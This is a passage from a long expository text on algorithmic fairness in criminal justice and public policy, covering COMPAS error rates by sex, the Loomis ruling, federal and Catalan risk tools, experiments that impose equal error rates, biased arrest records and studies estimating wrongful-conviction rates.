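COMPAS had almost equal error rates for men and women. It was still unfair to women by Northpointe's standard, because they reoffended less often than men at every score. Downey estimates that women received scores 1 to 2 points higher than men with the same actual risk.

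Downey's ROC curves for men and women nearly coincide, as in the worked example of a court where both sexes shared one curve. The results by race are closer to the second version of that example, where the evidence already reflected the difference in base rates.

Downey's thresholds fall between whole scores, so a county would have to approximate them or decide some cases at random. His figures imply that switching to these thresholds would wrongly flag about 206 fewer women and 205 more men. The tool would also miss about 174 more female reoffenders and 168 fewer male ones. Accuracy would barely change, from 65.4% to 65.3%, so in this data set the choice between equal error rates and predictive parity almost entirely affects how errors are divided between women and men.

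Downey used ProPublica's file with the extra reoffenders still in it. If those extra reoffenders were spread evenly between the sexes, about 55% of the men and 42% of the women whom COMPAS flagged actually reoffended, so most of the flagged women had no new offence on record.

COMPAS put women at a disadvantage on its score for reoffending in general, but not on its score for violent crime. After adjusting for age, race, criminal history and later reoffending, ProPublica found that women were 19.4% more likely than men to receive a medium or high general score. After similar adjustments, women's odds of receiving a medium or high score for violent crime were about half those of men.

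### Loomis and the use of sex in a score

A county that wanted COMPAS scores to mean the same for both sexes would have to take sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a case before the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, Loomis argued that a sentencing judge may not consider sex. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and his record under supervision, when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

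Loomis argued that this use of COMPAS violated his right to due process in three ways. The formula was a trade secret, so he could not check its accuracy. The score described a group of similar offenders instead of him, and it took his sex into account.

The court ruled unanimously against Loomis. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court held that counting sex makes the tool more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. Both sides had accepted that men reoffend more often on average, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). The court required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including one that some studies had raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately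 rates minorities as higher risks.

The same argument from accuracy led the court in the worked example to set a lower threshold for men. How much accuracy a tool gains by counting sex has to be measured, and in Broward County Downey's separate thresholds for men and women did not improve accuracy. He chose them to equalise predictive values, though, so another pair might improve it. The ruling also concerned the sentence of a man who had already pleaded guilty, so it does not settle whether a court could count a defendant's sex as evidence that he committed the crime.

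### Separate scales in American federal prisons

The US Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN, which scores men and women on separate scales. Each sex has one scale for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending, and each of the four scales has its own items, points and thresholds. The ratings affect how long people stay in prison. Prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those rated minimum or low on both of their scales can earn 5 more.

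Congress requires a yearly review of the tool. The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), followed 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had returned to federal custody or had a new arrest. For violent offences alone, the figures were 18.9% and 5.5%.

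The review uses the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the scales rank people. This is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. It ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 for PATTERN, compared with about 0.7 for COMPAS in Downey's analysis, although the two tools were tested on different populations.

The review's figures also imply that PATTERN's error rates differ between men and women. On the general scales, 48.0% of men and 18.8% of women were rated medium or high at their last assessment, a gap of 29 percentage points. If both error rates were equal, this gap could not be larger than the gap in reoffending, which was 15 points. Either men who did not reoffend were more likely to be rated medium or high than women who did not reoffend, or the scales missed a larger share of female reoffenders, or both. On the violent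 scales, the gap in ratings was 38 points and the gap in reoffending was 13.

The review found that the general scales overpredict reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian people of both sexes, who reoffended less often than white people with the same score. In Broward County, by contrast, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants in every COMPAS risk category. An article by the National Institute of Justice adds that some of PATTERN's violent scales underpredict violent reoffending among Black men and women and Native American men. The same tool can therefore put a group at a disadvantage on one scale and an advantage on another.

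These are failures of calibration, and officials have tried to reduce them. An earlier review had found mistakes in the tool's scoring and coding. Rebuilding the tool to correct them neither worsened nor solved the racial differences, but a later change in the thresholds reduced the tool's racial impact. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons also began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on records of new convictions, which might replace arrests as the outcome PATTERN predicts.

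Most of the testing comes from a small group. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) describe *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* as the first external validation of PATTERN, and they found the tool highly predictive. The National Institute of Justice also hired Labrecque and Hester as the consultants for its annual reviews.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about the same prisoner

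Audits by race and sex compare averages, so they can miss differences in how a tool treats individuals. Singh and Castillo (2026) studied this problem in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, using data from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. The German science news service idw publicised the study in November 2026 under the title *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* ("when in doubt, the lower risk").

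Singh and Castillo count people as reoffending only if they commit a new crime within five years and return to prison for it. They object to using arrests because arrest rates often differ between groups and because courts examine the evidence before convicting. Among 17,542 releases in Catalonia from 2010 to 2019, 47% of women and 38% of men reoffended. In Florida and in American federal prisons, men had the higher rate. The Catalan figure for women is less certain because only 655 of the releases were of women, but a tool that used sex there might well treat being female as a risk factor.

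The researchers trained simple points-based models and searched for versions that narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups of different age, sex and nationality with almost no loss of accuracy. They ended up with 78 models. The models weighted the same facts about a prisoner very differently, but all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. Two models picked at random made the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time.

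For the remaining 30% or so, the prediction depended on which model the prison used. Most of these people were close to the threshold. Equal error rates do not help to choose between the models, because two models can make the same number of mistakes in every group but about different people.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. The models then work like a jury that must be unanimous to convict, because a single low score prevents a prediction of reoffending. The table converts their results for 2019 into numbers per 1,000 people released, about 290 of whom reoffended.

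| | RisCanvi | Average single new model | Lowest score of 78 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 37 | 305 | 197 |
| Reoffenders missed | 244 | 49 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates between groups | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap in false negative rates between groups | 15.0 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

The lowest-score policy is more lenient and more accurate than a single new model. It is much harsher than RisCanvi, the tool in use, which has almost the same accuracy but flags very few people. A prisoner who would not reoffend has a 5% chance of a high rating from RisCanvi and a 28% chance under the lowest-score policy. Singh and Castillo regard the new models as a clear improvement because these models miss far fewer reoffenders. Someone who counted a false positive as nine times as bad as a false negative,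 as in the earlier derivation of the 90% standard of proof, would prefer RisCanvi despite its larger gaps between groups.

### What an audit can measure

An audit with complete records of scores and outcomes can measure how a tool's recorded errors differ between groups. Whether the true errors differ in the same way depends on how closely the records match actual crime. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 400 of each commit a new crime. The tool flags 60% of the offenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, so its true error rates are equal. Police then arrest 70% of the men who offended, 35% of the women who offended, and nobody who is innocent.

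| | True figure, both sexes | Recorded for men | Recorded for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 40% | 28% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 27% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 67% | 47% | 23% |

If women and men reoffended equally but police arrested women half as often for the same crimes, an auditor using arrest records would wrongly conclude that women reoffend half as often and that a flag is much weaker evidence of reoffending for a woman. The error rates would be closer to the truth, though the auditor would still find a gap where none exists. Women's lower recorded reoffending at each COMPAS score could therefore reflect less crime, fewer arrests for the same crimes, or both, and the Broward data cannot separate these explanations. Conviction records remove some mistaken arrests but still omit reoffenders whom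 the police never caught.

A rating can also change the outcome it predicts. If a high rating leads to closer supervision or treatment that prevents a crime, the audit records a false positive. A verdict cannot change whether the defendant committed the crime, so audits of verdicts would not have this problem.

A score's error rates can differ from those of the decisions that people make with it. The judge in Loomis's case said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. By contrast, Singh and Castillo cite reports that prosecutors in Catalonia quoted some prisoners' original high scores to oppose parole, even though prison staff had lowered those scores and explained why. To find out whether a tool makes decisions less equal, researchers would need to compare decisions made with and without it.

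A tool can pass an audit of its error rates without being useful. The National Institute of Justice held a forecasting contest that judged fairness by the differences in false positive rates between racial groups. Circo and Wheeler (2025), in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, explain that their winning entry met this criterion by rating everyone low risk, which made every group's false positive rate zero. They call the solution trivial and suggest changing the criterion. The entry would also have passed a comparison of false negative rates, which were 100% for every group.

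## Experiments that impose equal error rates on data

In the worked example of a court, the exact strength of the evidence determined the loss from equalising error rates. With real data, researchers have to estimate each person's risk, choose a rule and test it against recorded outcomes. Their estimates of the loss range from a 7% rise in violent crime to almost nothing, partly because the researchers equalised different things and measured the loss in different units.

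### Pretrial detention

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's Broward County records to estimate the downside of requiring equal false positive rates in pretrial detention. They studied 3,377 Black and white defendants and counted an arrest for a violent crime within two years as reoffending. Their risk model, which used all available information except race, ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

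Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, the rule detained 31% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants when it used a single threshold for everyone. Separate thresholds closed this gap but increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. Of the people detained with separate thresholds, 14% were lower-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. These figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data, with 70% used to set the rule and 30% to test it.

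Because the number of detainees was fixed, each of these lower-risk detainees took the place of a higher-risk defendant who went free. Out of 1,000 defendants, the rule would detain 300, and 42 of those would replace higher-risk defendants. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 would commit a violent crime if released, and the single threshold detains 100 of them. A 7% rise then means 107 violent offenders are free instead of 100. Seven more harmless people are in jail, and accuracy falls from 70.0% to 68.6%.

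The constraint left false negative rates free to differ, so equalising both error rates would have caused at least as large a loss. Demographic parity, which requires the same detention rate for both races, caused a larger loss. Violent crime rose by an estimated 9%, and 17% of detainees were lower-risk.

Berk and colleagues ran the reverse experiment for a jurisdiction concerned about racial bias in release decisions at arraignment. They fitted separate models to 13,396 Black and 6,604 white offenders and tuned them until predictions of no violent arrest within 21 months were about equally reliable for both groups.

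| | Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a violent crime | 11% | 6% |
| Predictions of no violent arrest that were correct | 93% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 49% | 93% |

The base rates differed by only five percentage points, but the false positive rate was twelve times as high for Black offenders as for white offenders. A model that flags nobody is right for 94% of white offenders but only 89% of Black offenders. To raise that 89% to 93%, the model has to flag many Black offenders, most of them wrongly.

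Changing these finished predictions at random to equalise their error rates would make them much less accurate. If officials flagged more white offenders at random until the white false positive rate also reached 24%, they would identify only about 28% of the white offenders later arrested for violence, compared with 51% of the Black ones. To equalise those percentages, they would then have to discard correct predictions about Black offenders.

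### A constraint that harms every group

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give a medical example in which equal error rates leave both groups worse off. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults using national health surveys from 2011 to 2018. They assumed screening was worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%, since a test also takes patients' time and money.

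At that threshold, screening misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%. White patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% would then take a test that is not worth taking for them, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would go without a test that is worth taking. The average benefit would fall in both groups, because the original threshold was the best one for each.

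In this example, a clinic can screen one more white patient without turning an Asian patient away, so no group gains from another group's loss. Criminal courts have no quota of convictions either, and equal error rates lowered accuracy for both men and women in the court example. But defendants, unlike patients, want an acquittal rather than an accurate decision. The innocent men in the court example gained from the higher threshold for men even though verdicts on men became less accurate.

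### Public programmes where the cost was negligible

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached a much more favourable result. They studied four tasks in which an agency can help only a limited number of cases:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
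- San Jose, California, could not inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry had a limited budget for students likely to drop out. The test selected 10,000 from about 300,000.
- In a hypothetical programme, the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose would review 1,000 school projects at risk of going unfunded.

The researchers set a separate threshold for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of the cases in need in every group, without lengthening the list. This criterion, called equal opportunity, equalises only the false negative rate. They chose the thresholds using earlier data and tested them on later data, as an agency would have to.

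Before the adjustment, the Kansas models reached a 50% higher share of white people in need than of non-white people in need, and some models in El Salvador had a disparity of 250%. After the adjustment, the Kansas programme reached Black and white people in need at nearly equal rates. The results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the data, varied more between periods. In all four tasks, precision (the share of selected cases that were in need) changed by less than one percentage point.

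### Why the estimates differ

The contrast with Broward County comes partly from the unit of measurement. In the example with 1,000 defendants, a 7% rise in violent crime corresponds to a drop from 33.3% to 31.0% in the share of detainees who would have been violent. That is still a larger loss than Rodolfa and colleagues found, but the two results are closer than "7% more violent crime" and "negligible" suggest.

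Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity may also matter, because a short list keeps the threshold high, where people in need are common both just above and just below it. Suppose an agency replaces 50 of the 500 people on its list, and 52% of those removed and 48% of those added are in need. The list then reaches two fewer people in need, and its precision falls by 0.4 points. On a longer list, the threshold is lower, where fewer people are in need, so the agency has to replace more people to close the same gap. However, the researchers also varied the length of the Kansas list and found almost no loss of precision at any length they tried. Scarcity is one of two hypotheses they offer. The other is that their models predicted about equally well for every group.

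The loss in precision also depends on the quality of the starting model. If a list contains the people with the highest true probabilities, replacing any of them with others lowers its expected precision. In one Kansas test, precision changed by an average of −0.06 points across all the models, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so it probably rose for many of them. Such rises can come from chance or from scores that were not the best available. Those tests therefore measure what an agency would lose by adjusting a model it could build, which can be less than the loss from adjusting the best possible rule.

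*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) supports this reading with more than 11,000 models trained for 11 tasks. In every task, adjusting the output of the most accurate model was enough to reach any of the best combinations of accuracy and equality in error rates. The experiments did not show the loss that Woodworth and colleagues proved possible when a court adjusts a finished model. When a model specially trained to be fair beats an ordinary one on both accuracy and equality in error rates, the ordinary model was probably not the most accurate one available.

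### One correction method on eight evaluations

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests whether a standard correction works equally well in different fields. It applies ThresholdOptimizer, a program based on the method of Hardt and colleagues, to finished models in eight evaluations, two of which use the same law school data. The table gives the gap in error rates between the most and least favoured groups, in percentage points, before and after running the program, which was set to equalise both error rates. Logistic regression and gradient boosting are two common types of model.

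| Data | Groups | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students passing the bar | Race | 54.3 → 6.0 | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| US incomes | Race | 72.8 → 31.4 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| COMPAS | Race | 70.1 → 65.4 | 100.0 → 65.9 |
| Students' maths results | Sex | 20.4 → 18.8 | 31.4 → 11.4 |
| Use of health care | Race | 3.4 → 3.0 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
| Consumer loans | Income | 3.8 → 4.7 | 5.3 → 4.9 |
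| Farm loans | Business type | 0.5 → 4.7 | 7.3 → 17.7 |

There were 21 tests, counting those of a third type of model, the random forest, and both law school evaluations. The program narrowed the gap in 12 of the 14 tests that started with a gap above 20 points, but in only 3 of the 7 that started with one below 10. A correction fitted to one sample can create a difference in the next, which matters most when the initial gap was small.

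The very large gaps for COMPAS come mostly from tiny groups. The test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the error rate for a single person can only be 0% or 100%. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the starting gap for gradient boosting from 100 points to 29.6. A separate problem is that random forests fit their training records almost exactly, so thresholds chosen on those records work poorly for new people. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate records, two corrections for demographic parity that had previously failed succeeded.

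Narla also reports losses of accuracy, but alongside the results for demographic parity, so the figures don't measure the loss from equalising error rates. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points for COMPAS and US incomes, 7 to 13 points for health care and up to 16 points for the law students. Even for demographic parity, these losses combine the effect of the fairness constraint with that of a change in threshold. The original models used the default threshold, while the corrected ones maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives correctly identified. About 91% of the original predictions about law students were correct, and maximising balanced accuracy can lower that share even without a fairness constraint. In the consumer loan data, one model had predicted that fewer than 4% of borrowers would default. After the correction it predicted default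 for about 40% in every income group, twice the true rate.

### Effects on other kinds of unfairness

A smaller gap in error rates can come with a larger gap elsewhere. Elzayn and Goldin tested their accounting identity in January 2026 on four data sets: COMPAS by race, American incomes by sex, and German loans and Portuguese bank marketing by age. They tried nine methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, including some that equalise one or both error rates. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to make the scores less accurate, which increased the total.

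The researchers also trained models with a penalty for giving different average scores to people in different groups who had the same outcome. As they raised the penalty, this difference shrank, but the risks of people with the same score differed more between groups. On COMPAS, a penalty that applied only to reoffenders changed the scores so much that the gap among non-reoffenders reversed direction. When the researchers instead gave the models more information, total unfairness fell along with squared error in all four data sets, although the mix of the different kinds of unfairness changed.

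### The best achievable trade-off

A poor method can make fairness appear to reduce accuracy more than it must. Separating the error caused by the method from the error caused by the fairness requirement takes an estimate of the lowest error any rule could achieve at each level of inequality. Sharma and colleagues published such estimates in November 2026, applying the method described earlier to simulated data, photographs that many people had labelled, and the American income data. For equal opportunity, their estimated limit was lower than the error of every existing method they compared with it, averaged over five runs.

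Many existing methods fell short of the limit even without a fairness constraint. Anyone who compared a constrained model from one of these methods with the best unconstrained rule would therefore blame the constraint for errors that the method makes anyway.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used to compute them. These probabilities came from the share of people who chose each label for the photographs, and from a logistic regression model for the income data.

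### Costs measured against biased records

All the experiments on crime measure accuracy against arrests, and some critics argue that this undermines the claim that fairness constraints reduce accuracy. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) writes that "there can be no general tradeoff between fairness and accuracy". A model's target is always a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. If the stand-in is biased against a group, a fairness constraint can reduce measured accuracy while improving actual accuracy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies this concern to models that predict reoffending. Its models appear to lose accuracy under demographic parity, but that accuracy is measured by whether police arrested the person again.

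Cofone also argues that equal error rates cannot conflict with accuracy because the standard is defined by accuracy. This argument fails because the standard only requires groups to have the same error rates, and a court can meet it by making more mistakes about one group. In the worked example of a court, the guilt or innocence of every defendant was known, and equalizing error rates still added about 25 wrong verdicts.

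The first argument is sound, but whether a constraint improves accuracy depends on the type of bias. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women commit a crime, and the evidence is as strong as in the worked court. Police record every crime by a man but miss a random quarter of the crimes by women. A model trained on these records underestimates the women's risk, so it sets a threshold of 1.35 for women and 1.00 for men. A constraint then requires the model to flag the same share of recorded offenders of each sex.

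| | Threshold for men | Threshold for women | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate rule according to the records | 1.00 | 1.35 | 80.4% | 83.4% |
| Equal false negative rates | 1.14 | 1.14 | 80.1% | 83.9% |

A researcher with only the records would report that the constraint lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, when it actually raised it by 0.5. The constraint works because the women with recorded crimes are a random sample of all the women who committed one, so the share of them that the model flags is a fair estimate of the share it flags among all women who committed a crime, even though the base rate in the records is wrong.

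This bias distorts the measured false positive rates, as in the earlier audit based on arrest records, because the women with no recorded crime include 125 undetected offenders. At the common threshold of 1.14, a researcher would calculate a false positive rate of 26% for women and 13% for men, although the true rate is 13% for both. A rule that equalised both error rates on these records would have to close a gap that exists only in the records, for instance by flagging more innocent men.

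*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a general version of this result. When the records omit many positive cases in one group or mislabel them as negative, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data can also be the most accurate rule on the true data. This requires the other group to be large and the labels not too unreliable. In the example, adding men would move the common threshold from 1.14 towards 1.00, the best value for both sexes. Neither equalising both error rates nor demographic parity recovers the best rule under such broad conditions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) finds that, under several models of bias, the rates in the biased data are weighted combinations of the true ones, as with the 26% above.

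The opposite bias would favour equalising false positive rates instead. If police also recorded some innocent men, chosen at random, as offenders, the men without a record would still be a random sample of innocent men, so the false positive rate would be the reliable one. If police mainly missed women against whom the evidence was weak, the recorded women would no longer be typical of female offenders, and even equal opportunity would rest on a distorted comparison.

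The gain also depends on the true base rates. In the example, men and women offend equally often, so the rule that is best in reality has equal error rates. In the worked court, where the base rates differ, the same constraint lowers accuracy even with perfect records.

For Broward County, the answer therefore depends on how completely police recorded violent crime by defendants of each race, which the data don't show. If police missed a larger share of the violent crimes committed by white defendants, the model underestimated those defendants' risk. Detaining more of them would then have raised violent crime by less than the estimated 7%, and might even have reduced it. If police recorded violent crime equally well for both races, the estimate doesn't need this correction.

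## Evidence on mistaken verdicts in real courts

Researchers can partly check a risk tool's predictions against later arrest records, but what happens after a trial rarely shows whether the defendant was guilty. To find out whether a court has equal error rates, a researcher would need to know how many innocent and guilty people it convicted and acquitted in each group. Most studies provide evidence only on convicted innocent people, because lawyers and laboratories re-examine some convictions but almost nobody re-examines acquittals.

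### Death sentences

US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of criminal convictions at 0.027%. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call this claim silly. The figure comes from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all in murder or rape cases, by all felony convictions, most of which nobody has ever reviewed.

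Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because courts and lawyers check them far more thoroughly than other sentences. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012.

American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004. Of these, 117, or 1.6%, were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of 2004. This figure understates the share who were innocent. Exoneration took ten years on average, and many of the prisoners had been sentenced less than ten years earlier. Courts had also reduced many sentences to life imprisonment, after which lawyers and judges gave the cases much less attention. Prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those who still did.

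The researchers corrected for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. It calculates the chance of exoneration in each period from only those prisoners who still face execution, and then combines the periods. Suppose courts exonerate 20 of 1,000 people on death row in the first ten years, then move 480 others to ordinary prisons and exonerate 10 of the remaining 500 over the next ten years. The simple proportion is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. But prisoners still on death row had a 2% chance of exoneration in each period, so a prisoner who stayed for all twenty years had a chance of 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%.

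With the real data, this chance was 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 5.2%. The method assumes that prisoners who left death row would have been as likely to be exonerated, had they stayed, as those who did stay. Gross and colleagues doubt this, because judges and governors sometimes reduce a sentence when they suspect the prisoner is innocent. The estimate would be 4.4% under the assumption that executed prisoners would have had no chance of exoneration and resentenced prisoners twice the average chance.

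Some exonerated people may be guilty. If 10% of them were, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to 3.7%. But the calculation also counts as guilty all 216 people who spent more than 21.4 years on death row without being exonerated, and some of them are probably innocent. Gross and colleagues therefore consider 4.1% a conservative estimate.

The estimate does not apply to other crimes. About 95% of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, usually with no evidence presented, while almost all death sentences follow a jury trial. The estimate may not even apply to people convicted of capital murder but not sentenced to death. Jurors with lingering doubts about guilt tend to choose life imprisonment, so innocent people are probably more common in this group.

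### DNA tests on old cases

An exoneration usually requires someone to take up a prisoner's case. A study in Virginia could include cases that no one had taken up, because Mary Jane Burton, a forensic serologist, and a colleague she had trained attached biological samples to their paper files, although state policy was to destroy such evidence. According to Prison Legal News, the Urban Institute, a research organisation, later examined 715 murder and sexual assault cases from 1973 to 1987, whether or not the convicted person claimed to be innocent. Its 2012 study found that 5% to 8% of the convictions were wrongful, and a 2017 follow-up found a rate of 11.6% for sexual assault convictions.

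Accounts of the 2012 result differ. *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners* (Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway, 2018) gives its figure as 3% of rape cases. DNA results also need interpretation, because a sample that does not match the convicted man clears him only if it came from the offender. The cases date from before police used DNA. Testing can now rule out some innocent suspects before trial, so the share of mistaken rape convictions may have fallen since.

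DNA evidence also cannot reveal every kind of mistake. It can show that police caught the wrong person, but it usually cannot show that a death was an accident or that sex was consensual. If convictions for crimes that never happened make up a larger share of mistaken convictions among women than among men, DNA evidence will miss a larger share of the mistaken convictions of women.

### Prisoners' own accounts

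Over five months from November 2015, Loeffler and colleagues used an anonymous questionnaire to ask all 2,846 men entering Pennsylvania's main reception prison about their convictions, and 2,678 answered at least part of it. About two thirds said their latest conviction was correct. Many of the others admitted some part in the crime but complained of an unfair trial, weak evidence or an exaggerated charge. Only 8% said they had done none of the things they were convicted of.

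Some of these men may have lied. To estimate how many, the researchers compared each man's number of convictions with the number he called wrongful. If every conviction has a 10% chance of being wrong, a man with three convictions will be innocent of all three only one time in a thousand. The researchers let this chance vary from man to man and estimated how many claims of complete innocence it could not account for. They judged claims from about 2% of the men to be implausible, which left 6%.

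Loeffler and colleagues treat 6% as an upper bound. Their test estimates how many claims are implausible but not which ones, and it would miss lies that follow a plausible pattern. The figure ranges from 2% for drunk driving to 40% for rape. The researchers assume that many of the men convicted of rape do not dispute the sexual contact but deny that it was a crime. Neither a DNA test nor the questionnaire could settle such a case.

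Earlier surveys of American prisoners put the rate of mistaken convictions at 6% and 14%, but in some states only about half of the prisoners took part. In other surveys, criminal justice officials estimated a rate of 0.5% to 3% for the whole system, not for the cases they had handled. The Pennsylvania survey has better coverage than any of these, but it included no women.

### Disagreement between judges and juries

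All of these studies begin with people whom courts convicted. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) also includes acquittals, by using a second opinion on each case. Its data cover 290 jury trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and the Phoenix area. The judge in each trial recorded the verdict he or she would have given without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of cases. In most of the other cases, the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted.

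The rate of agreement says something about accuracy even though nobody knows the right answers. Suppose judges and juries are each correct with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77, which gives *p* = 0.87.

Spencer sets aside the equation's second solution, 0.13, which would mean that judges and juries are usually wrong. The 87% estimate is probably too high, because the same lying witness can mislead both judge and jury, and agreement on a wrong verdict makes them look more accurate.

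To separate the two kinds of error, Spencer added the judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence and fitted a statistical model in which the correct verdict is an unobserved variable. Applied to 1,000 defendants, its estimates are:

| | Convicted by the jury | Acquitted by the jury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 619 | 101 | 720 |
| Innocent | 70 | 210 | 280 |

An estimated 25% of innocent defendants were convicted (standard error 7 percentage points), and an estimated 14% of guilty defendants were acquitted (standard error 3 points). About 10% of the people convicted were innocent. Judges would have convicted an estimated 37% of innocent defendants and acquitted 2% of guilty ones.

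In *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2007), Spencer compares these results with Blackstone's ratio. Juries acquitted only about 1.4 guilty people for each innocent person they convicted, but the standard error of 0.75 makes this ratio very uncertain.

The estimated wrongful conviction rate depends heavily on the model. When Spencer removed the direct link between guilt and the ratings of the evidence, it fell from 25% to 6%, and the estimated share of mistaken convictions fell from 10% to 1%. He rejected this version because it fitted the data significantly worse. The model may also count some guilty people as innocent, since a judge and jury can agree to acquit someone only because the evidence is weak.

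Spencer warns against applying his figures to other cases. The researchers who collected the data did not choose the courts at random. Several courts refused to take part, partly because they feared that convicted defendants would use the jurors' answers in appeals. Confidentiality rules prevented anyone from checking the verdicts against later appeals or DNA tests.

He does not estimate error rates by sex or race, and the sample was too small to compare them well. Even if half the defendants had been women, the standard error of the difference between men's and women's wrongful conviction rates would have been about 14 percentage points, so only a gap of roughly 27 points or more could have been clearly distinguished from chance.

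### What the estimates measure

| Evidence | Cases | Share of mistaken convictions | Wrongful conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exonerations (Gross and colleagues) | Death sentences, 1973–2004 | At least 4.1% | Not estimated |
| DNA tests in Virginia | Murder and sexual assault, 1973–1987 | 5% to 8% | Not estimated |
| Prisoners' accounts (Loeffler and colleagues) | Men entering prison in Pennsylvania | At most 6% | Not estimated |
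| Judge–jury agreement (Spencer) | 290 jury trials, 2000–2001 | 10% | 25% |

Equal error rates concern the last column, and knowing exactly which convictions were mistaken would not be enough to fill it in. Suppose a court convicts 1,000 men and 200 women, and a flawless investigation finds that 50 of the men and 10 of the women were innocent, which is 5% of each group. The court also acquits 200 men and 100 women, and nobody knows how many of them were innocent. The table gives three possibilities.

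| Innocent men acquitted | Innocent women acquitted | Wrongful conviction rate for men | Wrongful conviction rate for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | 25% | 25% |
| 50 | 90 | 50% | 10% |
| 200 | 10 | 20% | 50% |

The same convictions are compatible with innocent men and women facing an equal risk of conviction, with men facing a much higher risk, or with women facing a much higher risk. At least 20% of innocent men and 9% of innocent women were convicted. The rates would be this low only if everyone acquitted was innocent, and they rise towards 100% as the number of innocent people among the acquitted falls. To calculate the exact rate for either sex, the investigators would also need that sex's base rate or its wrongful acquittal rate, which they cannot get from a study of convictions.

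### Exonerations by race

A 2017 report by the National Registry of Exonerations found that Black Americans make up a larger share of exonerations for rape and murder than of the population. Newspapers took this as evidence that convictions of Black defendants are more often mistaken. Bjerk and Helland (2019), in *What Can DNA Exonerations Tell Us About Racial Differences*, explain why the conclusion does not follow directly. The number of DNA exonerations in a group is, on average,

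convictions × share of mistaken convictions × chance that an innocent convict wins a DNA exoneration.

A group can have more exonerations because courts convict more of its members, because more of those convictions are mistaken, or because its innocent prisoners are more likely to clear their names. Bjerk and Helland accounted for the number of convictions by comparing Black and white convicts sentenced for the same crime in the same state and year. Their data show only the product of the other two factors, so estimating the share of mistaken convictions requires an assumption about how likely innocent prisoners are to be exonerated.

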